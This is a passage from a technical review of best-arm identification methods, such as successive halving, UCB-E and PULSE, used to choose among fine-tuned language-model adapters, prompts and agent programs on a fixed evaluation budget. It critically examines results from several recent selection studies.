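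The theorem supports the claim that halving and successive rejects are close to the best possible in the worst case, up to constants. However, the constants are large, and the theorem applies only to very large budgets. For 64 candidates, its conditions require at least about 54 million calls, so it cannot show that halving is a near-optimal use of 6,400 calls.

Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, studied whether one method could be the best on every profile. A problem "admits a complexity" if each profile has a lower limit on the error rate and a single method reaches that limit on all of them. The fixed-confidence problem admits a complexity. Degenne proved that the fixed-budget problem does not when there are two candidates with right-or-wrong scores, or when scores are normally distributed and there are more than about 380 billion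 candidates.

*Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, 2026) filled the gap between these cases by proving that no such method exists for three or more candidates. The proof compares any method with an oracle that knows the true scores and fixes each candidate's share of the budget in advance. On at least one profile, the exponential rate at which the method's error probability falls is at most 1 / (1 + log(K) / 8) of the oracle's, or about 66% for 64 candidates. The reason is similar to the one behind the lower bound. The best division of the budget depends on which candidates are close to the top, and learning this uses part of the budget.

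Two candidates are a special case because neither can be dropped before the end. If their scores are normally distributed with equal variance, uniform evaluation gives the best possible rate on every profile, a result Imbens and colleagues credit to *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014). With right-or-wrong scores, no method is best everywhere, but Imbens and colleagues report a proof by Wang, Ariu and Proutiere that none beats uniform evaluation everywhere. Hwang and Park cite that proof without restricting it to two candidates, but the theorem of Imbens and colleagues shows that this broader claim is false for normal scores and three or more candidates.

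### Finding a candidate that is good enough

All these rates are for identifying the single best candidate, so they depend on the smallest gap. Zhao and colleagues argue that this standard usually means little until the sample is very large. They instead bound the chance that halving picks a candidate more than ε below the best, for any tolerance ε. The user does not have to choose ε beforehand, because the algorithm never uses it.

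Let g(ε) be the number of candidates within ε of the best, including the best itself. The new measure of difficulty is

H₂(ε) = (1 / g(ε/2)) × the largest value of i / gapᵢ², for i above g(ε).

Unlike H₂, H₂(ε) leaves out rivals within ε of the best, since choosing one of them is acceptable. It also divides the result by the number of candidates within ε/2 of the best, because only one of these has to survive. The chance of a shortfall above ε then falls roughly as exp(−B / H₂(ε)), ignoring logarithmic factors and constants.

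On the ladder with half-point steps, suppose any adapter within 5 points of the best will do. Eleven adapters qualify, and six of them are within 2.5 points. The first unacceptable adapter has rank 12 and a gap of 5.5 points, so H₂(ε) = (12 / 0.055²) / 6, or about 660. The measure for finding the exact best was 80,000, so accepting a shortfall of up to 5 points makes this problem about 120 times easier.

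The effect is stronger in large collections. Zhao and colleagues consider profiles in which gapᵢ = (i / K)^α, with α above 1/2. The ladder is close to the case α = 1, and such a curve also fitted the 150 best entries in a *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest. On these profiles H₂(ε) is below 4 / ε² however many candidates there are. Doubling the collection doubles the number of poor candidates to remove, but also the number of good ones that could win.

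Standard halving still has to test every candidate at the start, so its guarantee holds only when the budget exceeds roughly the largest i / gapᵢ² among the unacceptable candidates. This threshold grows with K, and on the ladder it is nearly 4,000 even before including the omitted constants. Zhao and colleagues also propose running halving on random subsets, which removes this requirement and matches the best possible rate on these profiles up to logarithmic factors.

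Zhao and colleagues also bound halving's expected shortfall on the worst possible profile. The bound is of order √(K / B), again up to logarithmic factors, which a modified version of halving removes. Uniform evaluation does nearly as well, because its averages over B/K items have errors of about the same size, and picking the highest of K averages adds only a factor of the square root of a logarithm. Halving's theoretical advantage therefore comes from favourable profiles, such as a few leaders ahead of a weak field.

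When the budget B is too small to test every candidate properly, Hwang and Park's method, Box Thirding, can fail in two ways. It may never test a good candidate properly, or it may test one and then choose a worse one. With N candidates, the probability of the first failure shrinks exponentially at a rate of B × g(ε/2) / N, and that of the second at a rate of B × ε² / N, up to constants. Their theorem uses the larger rate in its exponent, but adding the two probabilities justifies only the smaller one.

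Suppose 48 of the 958 usable Llama adapters are within 5 points of the best, and the budget is 6,400 calls. For a tolerance of 10 points, the first rate is about 320 and the second about 0.07. The method is almost certain to try at least one of the 48, but the bound gives no assurance that it will recognise a good adapter from so few items.

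## What happened when fine-tuned models were chosen this way?

Two studies from January 2026 tried these procedures on real fine-tuned models. Dhasade and colleagues chose among 48 adapters, a problem similar in size to the example with 64. Kahana and colleagues searched four families of public models, with 280 to 650 candidates in each. In both studies, successive halving found good models with fewer calls than uniform evaluation. Kahana and colleagues also report much larger gains from a modified schedule, but the published details of that schedule are inconsistent.

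### Forty-eight adapters and 200 items

Dhasade and colleagues built LORAUTER, a system that answers mixed requests with a pool of adapters. It first finds the best adapter for each of many known tasks by testing the pool on that task's small validation set. When a request arrives, the system finds the three known tasks most similar to it and combines their adapters. Successive halving is useful in the first step because testing every adapter on every task takes many calls.

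The experiments used 48 tasks, including translation, reading comprehension and judging whether a review is positive. Each task had one adapter trained on it, for Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Testing 48 adapters on 200 items takes 9,600 calls per task, or about 460,000 for all the tasks.

To compare the two procedures, Dhasade and colleagues ran the adapters on the validation items once and stored the outputs. They then replayed the selection 100 times at each budget, drawing new random subsets of the 200 items each time, and scored the chosen adapter on separate test items. They left out tasks with fewer than 200 validation items.

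Some tasks are scored by exact matches with the right answer, while translation and text generation are scored by overlap with a reference text. To average across tasks, the study divides each score by that of the adapter trained for the task, so 100% means doing as well as that adapter.

For both model sizes, successive halving came very close to its peak score with fewer than half the calls that uniform evaluation needed. Uniform evaluation reached a comparable score once it had enough calls, so successive halving saved calls but did not produce a better adapter.

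### Warm-up rounds and fresh scores

The standard algorithm starts from a budget and works out how many items each round can afford. Dhasade and colleagues set the number of items directly. It stays fixed during a few warm-up rounds and then grows by a constant factor. A separate setting determines what share of the adapters survives each cut. They do not report the values they used, but an example shows how the settings interact. Suppose that half the adapters survive each cut, the first two rounds use 10 items, and the number then doubles:

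| Round | Adapters | Items each | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (warm-up) | 48 | 10 | 480 |
| 2 (warm-up) | 24 | 10 | 240 |
| 3 | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| 4 | 6 | 40 | 240 |
| 5 | 3 | 80 | 240 |
| 6 | 2 | 160 | 320 |

This adds up to 1,760 calls, enough for uniform evaluation to test each adapter on 36 items. The first round takes 27% of the calls, compared with about 17% if every round got an equal share, so the warm-up works like a longer first round. With a growth factor below 2, later rounds would use fewer calls than earlier ones. Someone with a fixed budget has to adjust the settings until the total fits.

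Each cut uses only the scores from its own round, and each round draws its items from the whole validation set. In the example, the second cut therefore depends on 10 items, although the adapters have answered about 20 by then. Pooling the scores from both rounds would nearly double the evidence without any further evaluation. Pooling would matter less in the last round, which already covers 160 of the 200 items.

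Drawing from the whole set also means that items repeat between rounds. The two finalists have already answered about 98 of the last round's 160 items. Storing those answers would leave only about 62 new calls for each finalist, so a careful implementation could save more calls than this one did.

### An adapter made for the task

For each task, one of the 48 adapters had been trained on that task, and it was usually the one to pick. Dhasade and colleagues also list the test score of the adapter that did best on the full validation set. On the smaller model, this adapter and the task-trained one have identical scores for 30 of the 48 tasks, which suggests that they were usually the same adapter. On the larger model, the scores match for at least 35 tasks.

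The task-trained adapter often had a wide lead. In a separate test, the system picked one adapter for each request, first with the task-trained adapter in the pool and then without it. Removing it lowered the smaller model's score on SQuAD v2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, from 62% to 20%. Ten items are enough to rank two adapters that far apart correctly about 98% of the time. On classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative, the task-trained adapter and the choices made without it both scored 98%, so cutting that adapter early would not have lowered the score.

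An early cut carries little risk in both situations, because the best adapter is either too far ahead to be eliminated or has a substitute that does just as well. A team choosing among 64 adapters trained on the same data with different settings would not have a wide lead to rely on and might not have an equally good substitute.

Testing was still worthwhile, because the adapter trained on a task was sometimes a poor choice for it. On the smaller model, the adapters that did best in validation averaged 104.4% of the task-trained adapters' score. The largest gain was on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the score rose from 56% to 86%. On the larger model the average was 100.3%, so testing gained almost nothing. LORAUTER's combinations of three adapters averaged 101.2% on the smaller model and 98.8% on the larger one. When the task was known in advance, choosing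 one adapter by validation therefore worked slightly better than using the whole system.

On the smaller model, the two scores differ on 18 tasks, and the validation winner did better on 10 of them and worse on 8. Some of these differences are probably noise. Each test set has 50 items, so a fall from 46% to 38% is a difference of four answers. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error on 50 items is 6.5 points for one task and about 1 point for an average over 48 tasks. The 100 replays do not reduce this error because they redraw only the validation items, and the study's error bars cover only variation from the validation draw.

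The study measured only the score each procedure reached, so it doesn't show how often either one found the best adapter. The average score also depends on the normalisation. On the smaller model, the task-trained adapters averaged 13.1 on the translation measure, so a half-point drop there counts as a loss of about 4%, while a half-point drop in accuracy on sentiment tasks counts as a loss of 0.6%.

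Dhasade and colleagues also added 1,567 public adapters for the smaller model to the original 48. The system's score on known tasks fell only from 101.2% to 100.2%, even though a pool this large gives bad adapters many more chances to win by luck. This is reassuring about large collections, but the system combines three adapters per request, which can reduce the effect of one bad choice. They did not compare halving with uniform evaluation on the larger pool, where the saving would matter most.

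### Searching more than 2,000 public models

Kahana and colleagues worked with fine-tuned models that nobody had matched to a task. The models descended from four base models: Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each base model, they aimed to collect 400 full fine-tunes and 400 adapters, where that many existed, taking the 300 most popular of each type and 100 others at random. Many failed to download or run, which left 2,026 models.

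They tested every model on 2,500 items spread evenly over five benchmarks: two sets of general and science questions, one of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, one of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. The overall averages look like this:

| Family | Models | Random pick | Best official version | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B | 479 | 58.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 650 | 59.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% |
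| Mistral-7B | 280 | 43.1% | 55.6% | 69.6% |
| Llama-8B | 617 | 60.1% | 71.3% | 74.7% |

With this full table of answers, Kahana and colleagues could replay any selection procedure and look up the rank of the model it chose. They compared their modified halving with eight existing methods, including uniform evaluation and standard halving. Budgets ranged from 10 to 200 calls per model on average, and they repeated each search 100 times. For the 479 Qwen-3B models, the mean rank of the chosen model was as follows, with the mean shortfall in brackets:

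| Calls per model | Uniform evaluation | Standard halving | Modified halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 166 (6.1 points) | 69 (1.8) | 11 (0.6) |
| 50 | 91 (2.5 points) | 41 (1.3) | 3.5 (0.3) |
| 100 | 63 (1.8 points) | 18 (0.8) | 2.1 (0.1) |
| 200 | 30.5 (1.0 points) | 6.2 (0.4) | 1.4 (0.1) |

The ranks make the differences look larger than they are. With 50 calls per model, uniform evaluation chose models that ranked 91st on average but were only 2.5 points worse than the best. Many models in this family score close to the best, so the best official version ranks about 56th though it is only 1.6 points behind. The leaders in the Llama family are further apart, and modified halving fell short by 1.1 points there at 50 calls per model, even with a mean rank of 3. Standard halving fell short by almost the same amount among the Mistral models at 10 calls, with a mean rank of 15.

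The other three families show the same order at every budget for which there are figures for all three procedures. These are the mean shortfalls at 50 calls per model:

| Family | Uniform evaluation | Standard halving | Modified halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 2.1 points | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.3 points | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Llama-8B | 4.2 points | 2.7 | 1.1 |

Comparing standard halving with uniform evaluation tests early elimination most directly, because standard halving uses neither the new schedule nor shared items. In the Qwen-3B and Llama families, standard halving needed between 50 and 100 calls per model to match the average accuracy that uniform evaluation reached with 200. It needed between 25 and 50 in the Mistral family, and between 10 and 25 in the Qwen-7B family. Standard halving therefore needed at most half as many calls as uniform evaluation in every family, and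 at most an eighth as many in the Qwen-7B family. Kahana and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 50 times, but that figure compares their search with running every model on all 2,500 items.

### When searching is worse than not searching

A user can also skip the search and take the official version. In three of the four families, the official version beat the models chosen by both uniform evaluation and standard halving at 10 calls per model. In the Qwen-7B family, even with 200 calls per model (130,000 in total), uniform evaluation chose models that averaged 78.1%, compared with 78.3% for the official version. Standard halving did slightly better than the official version at 50 calls per model, with 78.4%.

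The Mistral family was different because the official version was weak. Even with only 10 calls per model, uniform evaluation picked a model that scored 10 points higher. A search therefore helps more when the default model is much worse than the best available. Comparing the default with a few candidates first could help to decide whether a large search is worthwhile.

Standard halving was not clearly the best of the existing methods. At 50 calls per model, its mean rank in the Qwen-3B family was 41, worse than the 30 for Bayesian elimination, which drops models that are unlikely to be the best given the answers so far. In the Mistral family, its mean rank was 7.7, compared with 4 for a confidence-bound method that accounts for the spread of each model's scores. But halving had the lowest mean rank of the eight methods in the Llama family. At 200 calls per model, several confidence-bound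 methods came within a rank or two of the modified version of halving in the Llama and Mistral families. Halving is still easier to run in large batches.

### One large cut after 60% of the budget

The modified version gives every model the same number of items until it has spent 60% of the budget. It then keeps the best 100 models and drops the rest, about 80% of a typical family. Those 100 models go through four more rounds, and the number of items per model roughly doubles each time.

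Kahana and colleagues chose this schedule because most uploads are much worse than the best model, and some hardly work. The average Qwen-3B model is 14 points behind the best, and the average Mistral model is 26 points behind. A short test can identify most of these weak models, so several rounds of halving among them would waste calls.

The modified version's first cut, which the paper calls aggressive, is in one respect gentler than standard halving. It drops no models until every model has answered 30 items, which gives a good model with an unlucky start more time to recover. With 479 models and 50 calls per model, the standard algorithm gets down to 240 models after 5 items each, to 120 after 16 and to 60 after 38.

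The schedule also agrees with the rule of Imbens and colleagues. To beat uniform evaluation on every score profile at large budgets, a schedule should test each of these 479 models on more than 25 items before cutting them to 100. A cut after 30 items meets this condition, unlike a cut after five. Standard halving, which gives the first round an equal share of the budget and leaves careful evaluation to the later rounds, suits these collections poorly.

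An ablation, which switches parts of a method on and off, separates the new schedule from the use of shared items. The table gives mean ranks:

| Calls per model | Version | Qwen-3B | Qwen-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard halving | 69.3 | 62.9 | 15.2 | 75.2 |
| 10 | With shared items only | 51.9 | 45.4 | 12.7 | 56.2 |
| 10 | With new schedule only | 12.6 | 10.4 | 2.8 | 11.1 |
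| 10 | With both | 11.3 | 15.8 | 2.6 | 15.4 |
| 50 | Standard halving | 41.0 | 29.6 | 7.7 | 29.9 |
| 50 | With shared items only | 10.6 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| 50 | With new schedule only | 5.4 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 50 | With both | 3.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The schedule had a larger effect than shared items at both budgets. At 50 calls per model, shared items helped in all four families under either schedule. At 10 calls, they helped under the standard schedule, but under the new one they made the ranks slightly better in two families and worse in the other two.

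Kahana and colleagues attribute the mixed result at 10 calls to noise. An unrepresentative draw of items may also have contributed, because it can set back a whole group of similar models when they share items. At 10 calls, the first round has only six items, and six items drawn at random from five equally large benchmarks miss at least one benchmark 88% of the time. With 30 items, that chance is below 1%.

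The ablation does not include uniform evaluation with shared items, so it cannot show how large the modified version's lead would be if both methods used shared items.

### Does the published schedule fit its budget?

Kahana and colleagues list the number of items per model in each of the five rounds. At 50 calls per model, the list reads 30, 75, 150, 300 and 600. These are probably running totals, because at the largest budget the five numbers add up to 4,620 and there are only 2,500 items. They do not say how many models remain after the later cuts. If the number halves each time, the search of the 479 Qwen-3B models costs this much:

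| Round | Models | Items so far | New calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 479 | 30 | 14,370 |
| 2 | 100 | 75 | 4,500 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 3,750 |
| 4 | 25 | 300 | 3,750 |
| 5 | 12 | 600 | 3,600 |

The total is 29,970 calls, which exceeds the budget of 479 × 50 = 23,950 by 25%. The excess is 8% for Qwen-7B and 11% for Llama-8B. It is largest for the 280 Mistral models, where the schedule would take 24,000 calls instead of the budgeted 14,000. That search could stay within its budget only if the second cut went straight from 100 models to two. If the listed numbers are new items in each round, the excess is even larger.

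Extra calls of this size cannot explain the whole lead. At a nominal 25 calls per model, the modified version had mean ranks of 5.3, 12.3, 1.9 and 8.0 in the four families, compared with 30.0, 28.9, 4.0 and 29.9 for the best of the eight existing methods at 50 calls per model. On the same assumption about later cuts, the modified version would have used about 15,100 calls for Qwen-3B, compared with the 23,950 allowed to the others, and it would also have used fewer in the other three families.

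The results at 10 calls per model raise a more serious doubt. On that schedule no model answers more than 120 items, or 232 if the listed numbers count only new items. Yet the new schedule alone, without shared items, had mean ranks of 12.6, 10.4, 2.8 and 11.1, much lower than the 30.5, 45.0, 10.6 and 54.8 for uniform evaluation with 200 items for every model.

This should not happen. When every model answers the same number of items, each drawn separately, and nothing else is known about the models, the best choice is the model with the highest average. A person with 200 answers per model could imitate the elimination schedule by ignoring most of them, and ignoring answers cannot improve the choice on average. Even 232 items would give the finalists only 16% more answers than under uniform evaluation, far too few to lower the mean rank from 45 to 10. Either the later rounds used more items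 than the list shows, or uniform evaluation did worse in these experiments than it should have. In the second case, standard halving's lead would be exaggerated too.

The results for successive rejects, which drops one model at a time, are also puzzling. At 50 calls per model, its mean rank was about two to three times that of standard halving in every family. Yet by its usual formula, each remaining Qwen-3B model would answer 16 items before the field was cut to 240 models, compared with 5 under halving, and 62 items before it was cut to 60, compared with 38. With more evidence at these early cuts, successive rejects should not do so much worse than halving, unless its implementation differs from the formula.

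The theory and the direction of the results in all four families still support a long first round. The size of the improvement is less certain. In the ablation at 10 calls per model, the new schedule alone improved the mean rank among the Qwen-3B models from 69 to about 13, but a team planning a search should not count on a gain that large.

### The same items for searching and judging

The study scores each choice by its average over the same 2,500 items that the search draws from. At 200 calls per model, the modified version's finalists have answered up to 2,400 of these items, so the last comparison almost reproduces the ranking used to judge it. If a model averages 73% on 2,400 of the items, the standard error is about 0.2 points for estimating its average on all 2,500, but 0.9 points for estimating its score on new questions of the same kind.

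Differences at the top of the table are smaller than that. In the Qwen-3B family, mean ranks of 1.4 and 3.5 correspond to average accuracies only 0.2 points apart. The experiment shows how well each procedure recovers a benchmark ranking, but it didn't use a held-out set of items to test which of the leading models is best on new questions.

The reported advantages of obscure models need the same caution. Kahana and colleagues found the best model for each benchmark by comparing hundreds of models on about 500 items. If 479 models all had a true score of 70% and independent errors, the highest score would be about 6 points too high. Errors on shared items are not independent, so the real inflation is smaller. Luck could still account for part of the ten single-benchmark gains in the two Qwen families, which are all 5.5 points or less. The mathematics gains from 83.2% to 96.0% in the Llama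 family and from 40.6% to 80.7% in the Mistral family are too large for luck to explain.

Kahana and colleagues designed the schedule after seeing how the scores were distributed and then tried it on the same four families, so it has had no independent test. Repeating each search 100 times shows how much the draw of items matters, but the models stay the same, so there are only four cases. A fifth family with many good models and few broken ones might need a different first cut. The share of models removed by keeping 100 also depends on the size of the collection. It is 85% of the 650 Qwen-7B models and 64% of the 280 Mistral models, and it would be none of a collection of 64 adapters.

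The call counts also leave out the work of finding out whether each model does better with or without its system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each question. Kahana and colleagues ran every model both ways and kept the better result for each benchmark. Someone without those results would not know which to use, and trying both during the search would double the calls or halve the number of items.

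The supply of labelled items is a tighter limit for most teams. The headline result on Kahana and colleagues' project page is a top-three model found with an average of 50 calls per candidate, but the calls are spread unevenly, and the finalists answer 600 items or more. With a validation set of 200 items, the modified schedule would have to stop partway through its fourth round. Uniform evaluation on 200 items per model still picked a model that ranked 30th on average among the Qwen-3B models, with a shortfall of 1 point.

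## What do experiments on other kinds of candidates add?

Researchers have tried similar procedures on training recipes, unrelated language models, prompts, and programs that direct a model's work. These candidates differ from fine-tunes of one base model in how noisy their scores are, how close those scores are to each other, and how much work each test takes. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on reducing the work of evaluation and concluded that the savings depend on how hard the choice is. When the leading models are close, a method may need almost the whole benchmark. They also want researchers to state what a method saves, because it may be human reviews rather than model runs.

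### Training recipes

*FIESTA* (Moss, Moore and colleagues, 2019) compared halving with uniform evaluation on 12 sentiment models, which classify a restaurant reviewer's opinion of a given target, such as the service. The models used four neural-network designs, each with three sizes of word vectors. Each evaluation trained a model from scratch with a new random seed and a new random split of the data, then scored it on the test portion.

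With a budget of 204 evaluations, uniform evaluation trains and tests each of the 12 models 17 times. Halving trains and tests all 12 models four times, the best six another eight times, the best three another 17 times and the last two another 25 times, so each finalist is evaluated 54 times. In 10,000 runs, halving chose the best model 99% of the time and uniform evaluation 85%. Both procedures drew a new split for every evaluation, so the difference comes from early elimination, not from shared items.

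The size of the advantage does not carry over to finished adapters. Each score in this experiment is an average over a whole test set, so 17 scores hold far more information than 17 right-or-wrong answers. The noise also has another source, because retraining with a new seed changes the model, while a finished adapter's seed is fixed. The experiment is closer to the problem of a team choosing a fine-tuning recipe to reuse on future data. Testing only one adapter per recipe, even on many items, would not show how much of its score came from a lucky seed.

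Moss and colleagues also tested a fixed-confidence method, top-two Thompson sampling, on eight of the models. It keeps a running probability that each model is the best. At each step it draws two different models according to those probabilities, evaluates one of the two at random and updates the probabilities. It stops when one model's probability passes the target. To run several evaluations at once, they used ordinary Thompson sampling, which draws models from the same probabilities without the pairing. The table gives the average number of evaluations over 500 runs:

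| Tolerated risk of error | Uniform evaluation | Top-two sampling | Batches of four | Batches of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 281 | 130 | 282 | 315 |
| 10% | 206 | 96 | 144 | 178 |
| 20% | 128 | 65 | 76 | 106 |

Choosing one evaluation at a time halved the amount of evaluation needed. At the strictest setting, choosing evaluations in batches eliminated this reduction, though Moss and colleagues attribute part of the loss to ordinary Thompson sampling, which concentrates too heavily on the current leader. Successive halving avoids this problem because each of its rounds is already a batch.

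### Confidence bounds on whole models and prompts

Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, used UCB-E, a method that Audibert and colleagues proposed alongside successive rejects. It gives each candidate an optimistic score,

average so far + √(a / number of items answered),

and spends the next call on the candidate with the highest one, using a random item that the candidate has not yet answered. At the end it picks the highest plain average. The constant a controls how much the method favours candidates with few answers. Its guarantee requires a value based on H₁, the sum of 1 / gap² over the rivals, which nobody knows beforehand. Zhou and colleagues set a to 1 throughout.

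With a = 1, an adapter that has 75 of 100 items right gets an optimistic score of 85%. An adapter with 10 of 16 right gets 87.5%, so it receives the next call even though its average is 12.5 points lower.

UCB-E adapts to the score profile without a schedule. In the earlier profile, one adapter scores 80%, three score 75% and sixty score 50%. If we assume for simplicity that every average equals the true score, the top four would all finish the 200 items after about 1,400 calls, and each weak adapter would have answered about ten by then. Standard halving takes 3,816 calls to get its eight finalists through all 200 items. But if the other 63 adapters all score 70%, UCB-E spreads its calls almost as evenly as uniform evaluation does. The best adapter finishes its 200 items, and each of the others answers about 98.

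Zhou and colleagues tested the method on six complete tables of scores. AlpacaEval contains open-ended requests, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the responses. GSM8K contains school math problems, and PIQA contains questions about everyday physical tasks.

| Candidates | Items | H₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 154 language models on AlpacaEval | 805 | 966 |
| The same without GPT-4 Turbo | 805 | 4,462 |
| 103 combinations of model and settings on PIQA | 1,000 | 10,273 |
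| 122 combinations of model and settings on GSM8K | 1,000 | 20,562 |
| 177 prompts for one model on PIQA | 1,546 | 66,284 |
| 205 prompts for one model on GSM8K | 784 | 107,445 |

Each method ran 50 times with different random seeds. One baseline draws an item, runs every candidate on it and then draws another, which amounts to uniform evaluation with shared items. A choice counted as correct if the model was practically as good as the best, for instance within a tenth of a point. On AlpacaEval without GPT-4 Turbo, UCB-E chose correctly in every trial after scoring 8% of the model-item pairs, or about 64 items per model on average. The baselines needed 80% to 90%.

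The share of the table needed for perfect results rose from just under 5% on the easiest problem to more than 20% on the hardest. Prompts for one model were harder to separate than different models because their scores lie closer together. Adapters trained for the same task on one base model are probably more like the prompts than like the different models. The ladder of 64 adapters spaced half a point apart has an H₁ of about 65,000, nearly the same as for the PIQA prompts.

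These percentages overstate how much would be saved on a smaller validation set. The precision of an average depends mainly on the number of items, and only slightly on their share of the benchmark. A fifth of the GSM8K table is an average of 157 items per prompt. With a validation set of 200 items, evaluating 157 per prompt would take 78% of the table and well over the 6,400 calls.

Zhou and colleagues did not test halving, but Kahana and colleagues compared it with UCB-E on public fine-tunes. UCB-E was slightly ahead of standard halving in all four families at 200 calls per model. However, UCB-E works less well with large batches. Zhou and colleagues used 32 calls at a time, and batches of 128 did much worse.

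### Choosing among prompts

A common way to improve a prompt is to have a language model write many versions and keep the one that scores best on a development set. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, noted that most work focused on how to write the versions, and that many systems tested every version on every item. They treated choosing a version as a fixed-budget bandit problem, with prompts as the arms.

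The TRIPLE framework includes standard halving and continuous rejection, which can drop a prompt after any call instead of waiting for the end of a round. On GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, these two methods improved average performance by 3% to 16% over other methods that also ignored the wording of the prompts. That range covers both methods and several baselines, so it does not isolate halving's advantage over uniform evaluation.

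Shi and colleagues object to some earlier bandit methods for prompts because those methods try to maximise total reward during the search. That objection does not apply to UCB-E, which Audibert and colleagues designed to pick a single arm at the end.

When there are more prompts than calls, halving cannot test every prompt even once. Shi and colleagues turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a score for one prompt also gives information about similar prompts. One version groups the prompts into clusters, and another fits a function that predicts a prompt's score from its embedding. In this setting, these versions beat their own baselines by 16% to 45% on average.

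Halving can be applied directly to adapters, but without the embeddings used for prompts. Prompts for one task often differ by only a few words, and their text is available. Undocumented adapters have no such text, so a method that shares information among them has to rely on something else, such as their answers.

### Predicting answers that nobody has collected

Zhou and colleagues' other method, UCB-E-LRF, shares information in this way. It assumes that a few patterns explain most of the score table. The simplest version worked best. It gives each candidate one number for strength and each item one number for easiness, and multiplies the two to predict the score. For example, a candidate with strength 0.9 has a predicted score of 0.72 on an item with easiness 0.8.

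The method first fills in a randomly chosen 5% of the table. It then fits 64 such models, each with some of the known answers left out, and treats a cell as uncertain when their predictions for it disagree. The method uses its next calls to evaluate the candidate with the best optimistic score, choosing the items where the predictions for that candidate are least certain.

On the two hard sets of prompts, this saved about 10% of the table compared with UCB-E. On easier problems such as AlpacaEval, plain UCB-E needed 2% to 3% less. On the GSM8K prompts, most of the gain disappeared when Zhou and colleagues used the predictions only for scoring and drew the items at random, so the predictions were most useful for choosing which items to evaluate.

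Predicted answers can also mislead. Tolochinsky and colleagues compared three versions of UCB-E. One used no predictions, one treated them as real answers, and their own method, PULSE, corrected them. The version that treated predictions as real answers did worst on both of their benchmarks at every budget.

PULSE makes the correction by checking predictions against new answers. Suppose an adapter has answered 100 of 200 items and got 70 right, and the model predicts 60 right answers among the other 100. The adapter now answers 20 of those, drawn at random. The model predicted 12 right answers in this batch, but the adapter gets 14. If the same error holds for all 100 remaining items, the model is 10 answers too low. The corrected estimate is

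(70 + 60 + 10) / 200 = 70%.

Treating the predictions as real would give (70 + 14 + 48) / 200 = 66%. The correction is unbiased even when the model is poor, because the items are drawn at random, but poor predictions make it noisier. PULSE therefore gives the predictions less weight when earlier checks went badly.

Tolochinsky and colleagues used saved scores for 4,400 language models on two benchmarks, one with about 12,000 questions and one with about 9,500. They fitted the statistical model's item parameters on the older half of the language models and searched for the best one in the newer half. They also built sets of 1,000 strong models in which the best led the runner-up by one, two or three points. Over 500 repetitions, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time.

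A team with 64 new adapters could use this only if it had saved answers from many earlier models on the same items, and if those models resembled the new ones. Ling and colleagues report that when the new models are much stronger than the old ones, past answers may lose enough of their advantage that random sampling becomes competitive.

PULSE also suits long benchmarks better than short ones. Its final score is the average of the estimates it made at each step, including the noisy early ones. So even after an adapter has answered all 200 items, its PULSE score generally differs from its actual average on those items. Tolochinsky and colleagues did not compare PULSE with halving.

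### Saving labels instead of calls

Sometimes running the models is cheap but getting the right answers is expensive, for example when a specialist has to write them. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this case called Select-LLM. Every candidate first answers every item, and the method then selects which items to send for labelling.

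It keeps a probability that each candidate is the best and picks the item q with the smallest value of

Σⱼ Σₖ P(j) × P(k) × similarity of the answers from j and k to q.

The sums run over all the candidates. If two adapters each have a probability of one half, an item on which their answers match scores 1, and an item on which their answers have nothing in common scores 0.5. The method sends the second item for labelling because its label will be evidence for one adapter over the other. It then raises the probability of the candidates whose answers were closest to the label.

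Durmazkeser and colleagues replayed saved answers from 156 models on 23 datasets, with 1,000 random samples of each dataset. They counted the labels needed to identify the best model in every sample. Select-LLM needed fewer labels than the strongest of five other ways to choose items, ranging from 14.9% fewer on Russian-to-English translation to 81.8% fewer on news summaries.

Select-LLM was less reliable in its early stages. On GSM8K, when it had enough labels to pick the best model in 70% of samples, its choice in one sample in twenty still fell short by 14.4% or more of the best score. With the same number of randomly chosen labels, the corresponding shortfall was 2.4%. Select-LLM starts by labelling the items on which the models disagree most, and a few such items can favour a poor model.

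For 64 adapters and 200 items, Select-LLM would need all 12,800 answers, twice the budget, before choosing the first item to label. It solves a different problem from halving, which reduces the number of runs and assumes the labels already exist. The experiments included no bandit method.

### Replaying 24 searches for agent programs

Luo and colleagues had a language model write 80 agent programs per run, one after another, using the scores of earlier programs to propose better ones. They used four benchmarks and two search systems, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, with three random seeds for each combination. In all 24 runs, every working program answered all 300 search items.

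With the full tables saved, Luo and colleagues could replay each run with some of the answers hidden, leaving the programs and their order unchanged. The first ten programs kept all 300 answers, and each later program kept 60. They then measured how often the resulting scores correctly ordered pairs of programs whose full averages differ by at most 3 points, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

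| Items given to later programs | Same items for all | Separate items |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.9% | 62.6% |
| Informative | 73.2% | 67.4% |

Sharing items helped in both rows, but by only 2.3 percentage points when the items were random. The paired variance formula would predict a gain of about this size. With the variances from the earlier two-by-two example, a gap of 1.5 points and 60 items, the chance of getting the right order is about 60% with shared items and 57% with separate ones.

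Using informative items, on which the programs' results vary most, made a larger difference, and sharing items helped more when they were informative. All four figures come from scores that combine real answers with predictions for the missing ones. For shared informative items, replacing these scores with plain averages lowered the figure from 73.2% to 69.8%.

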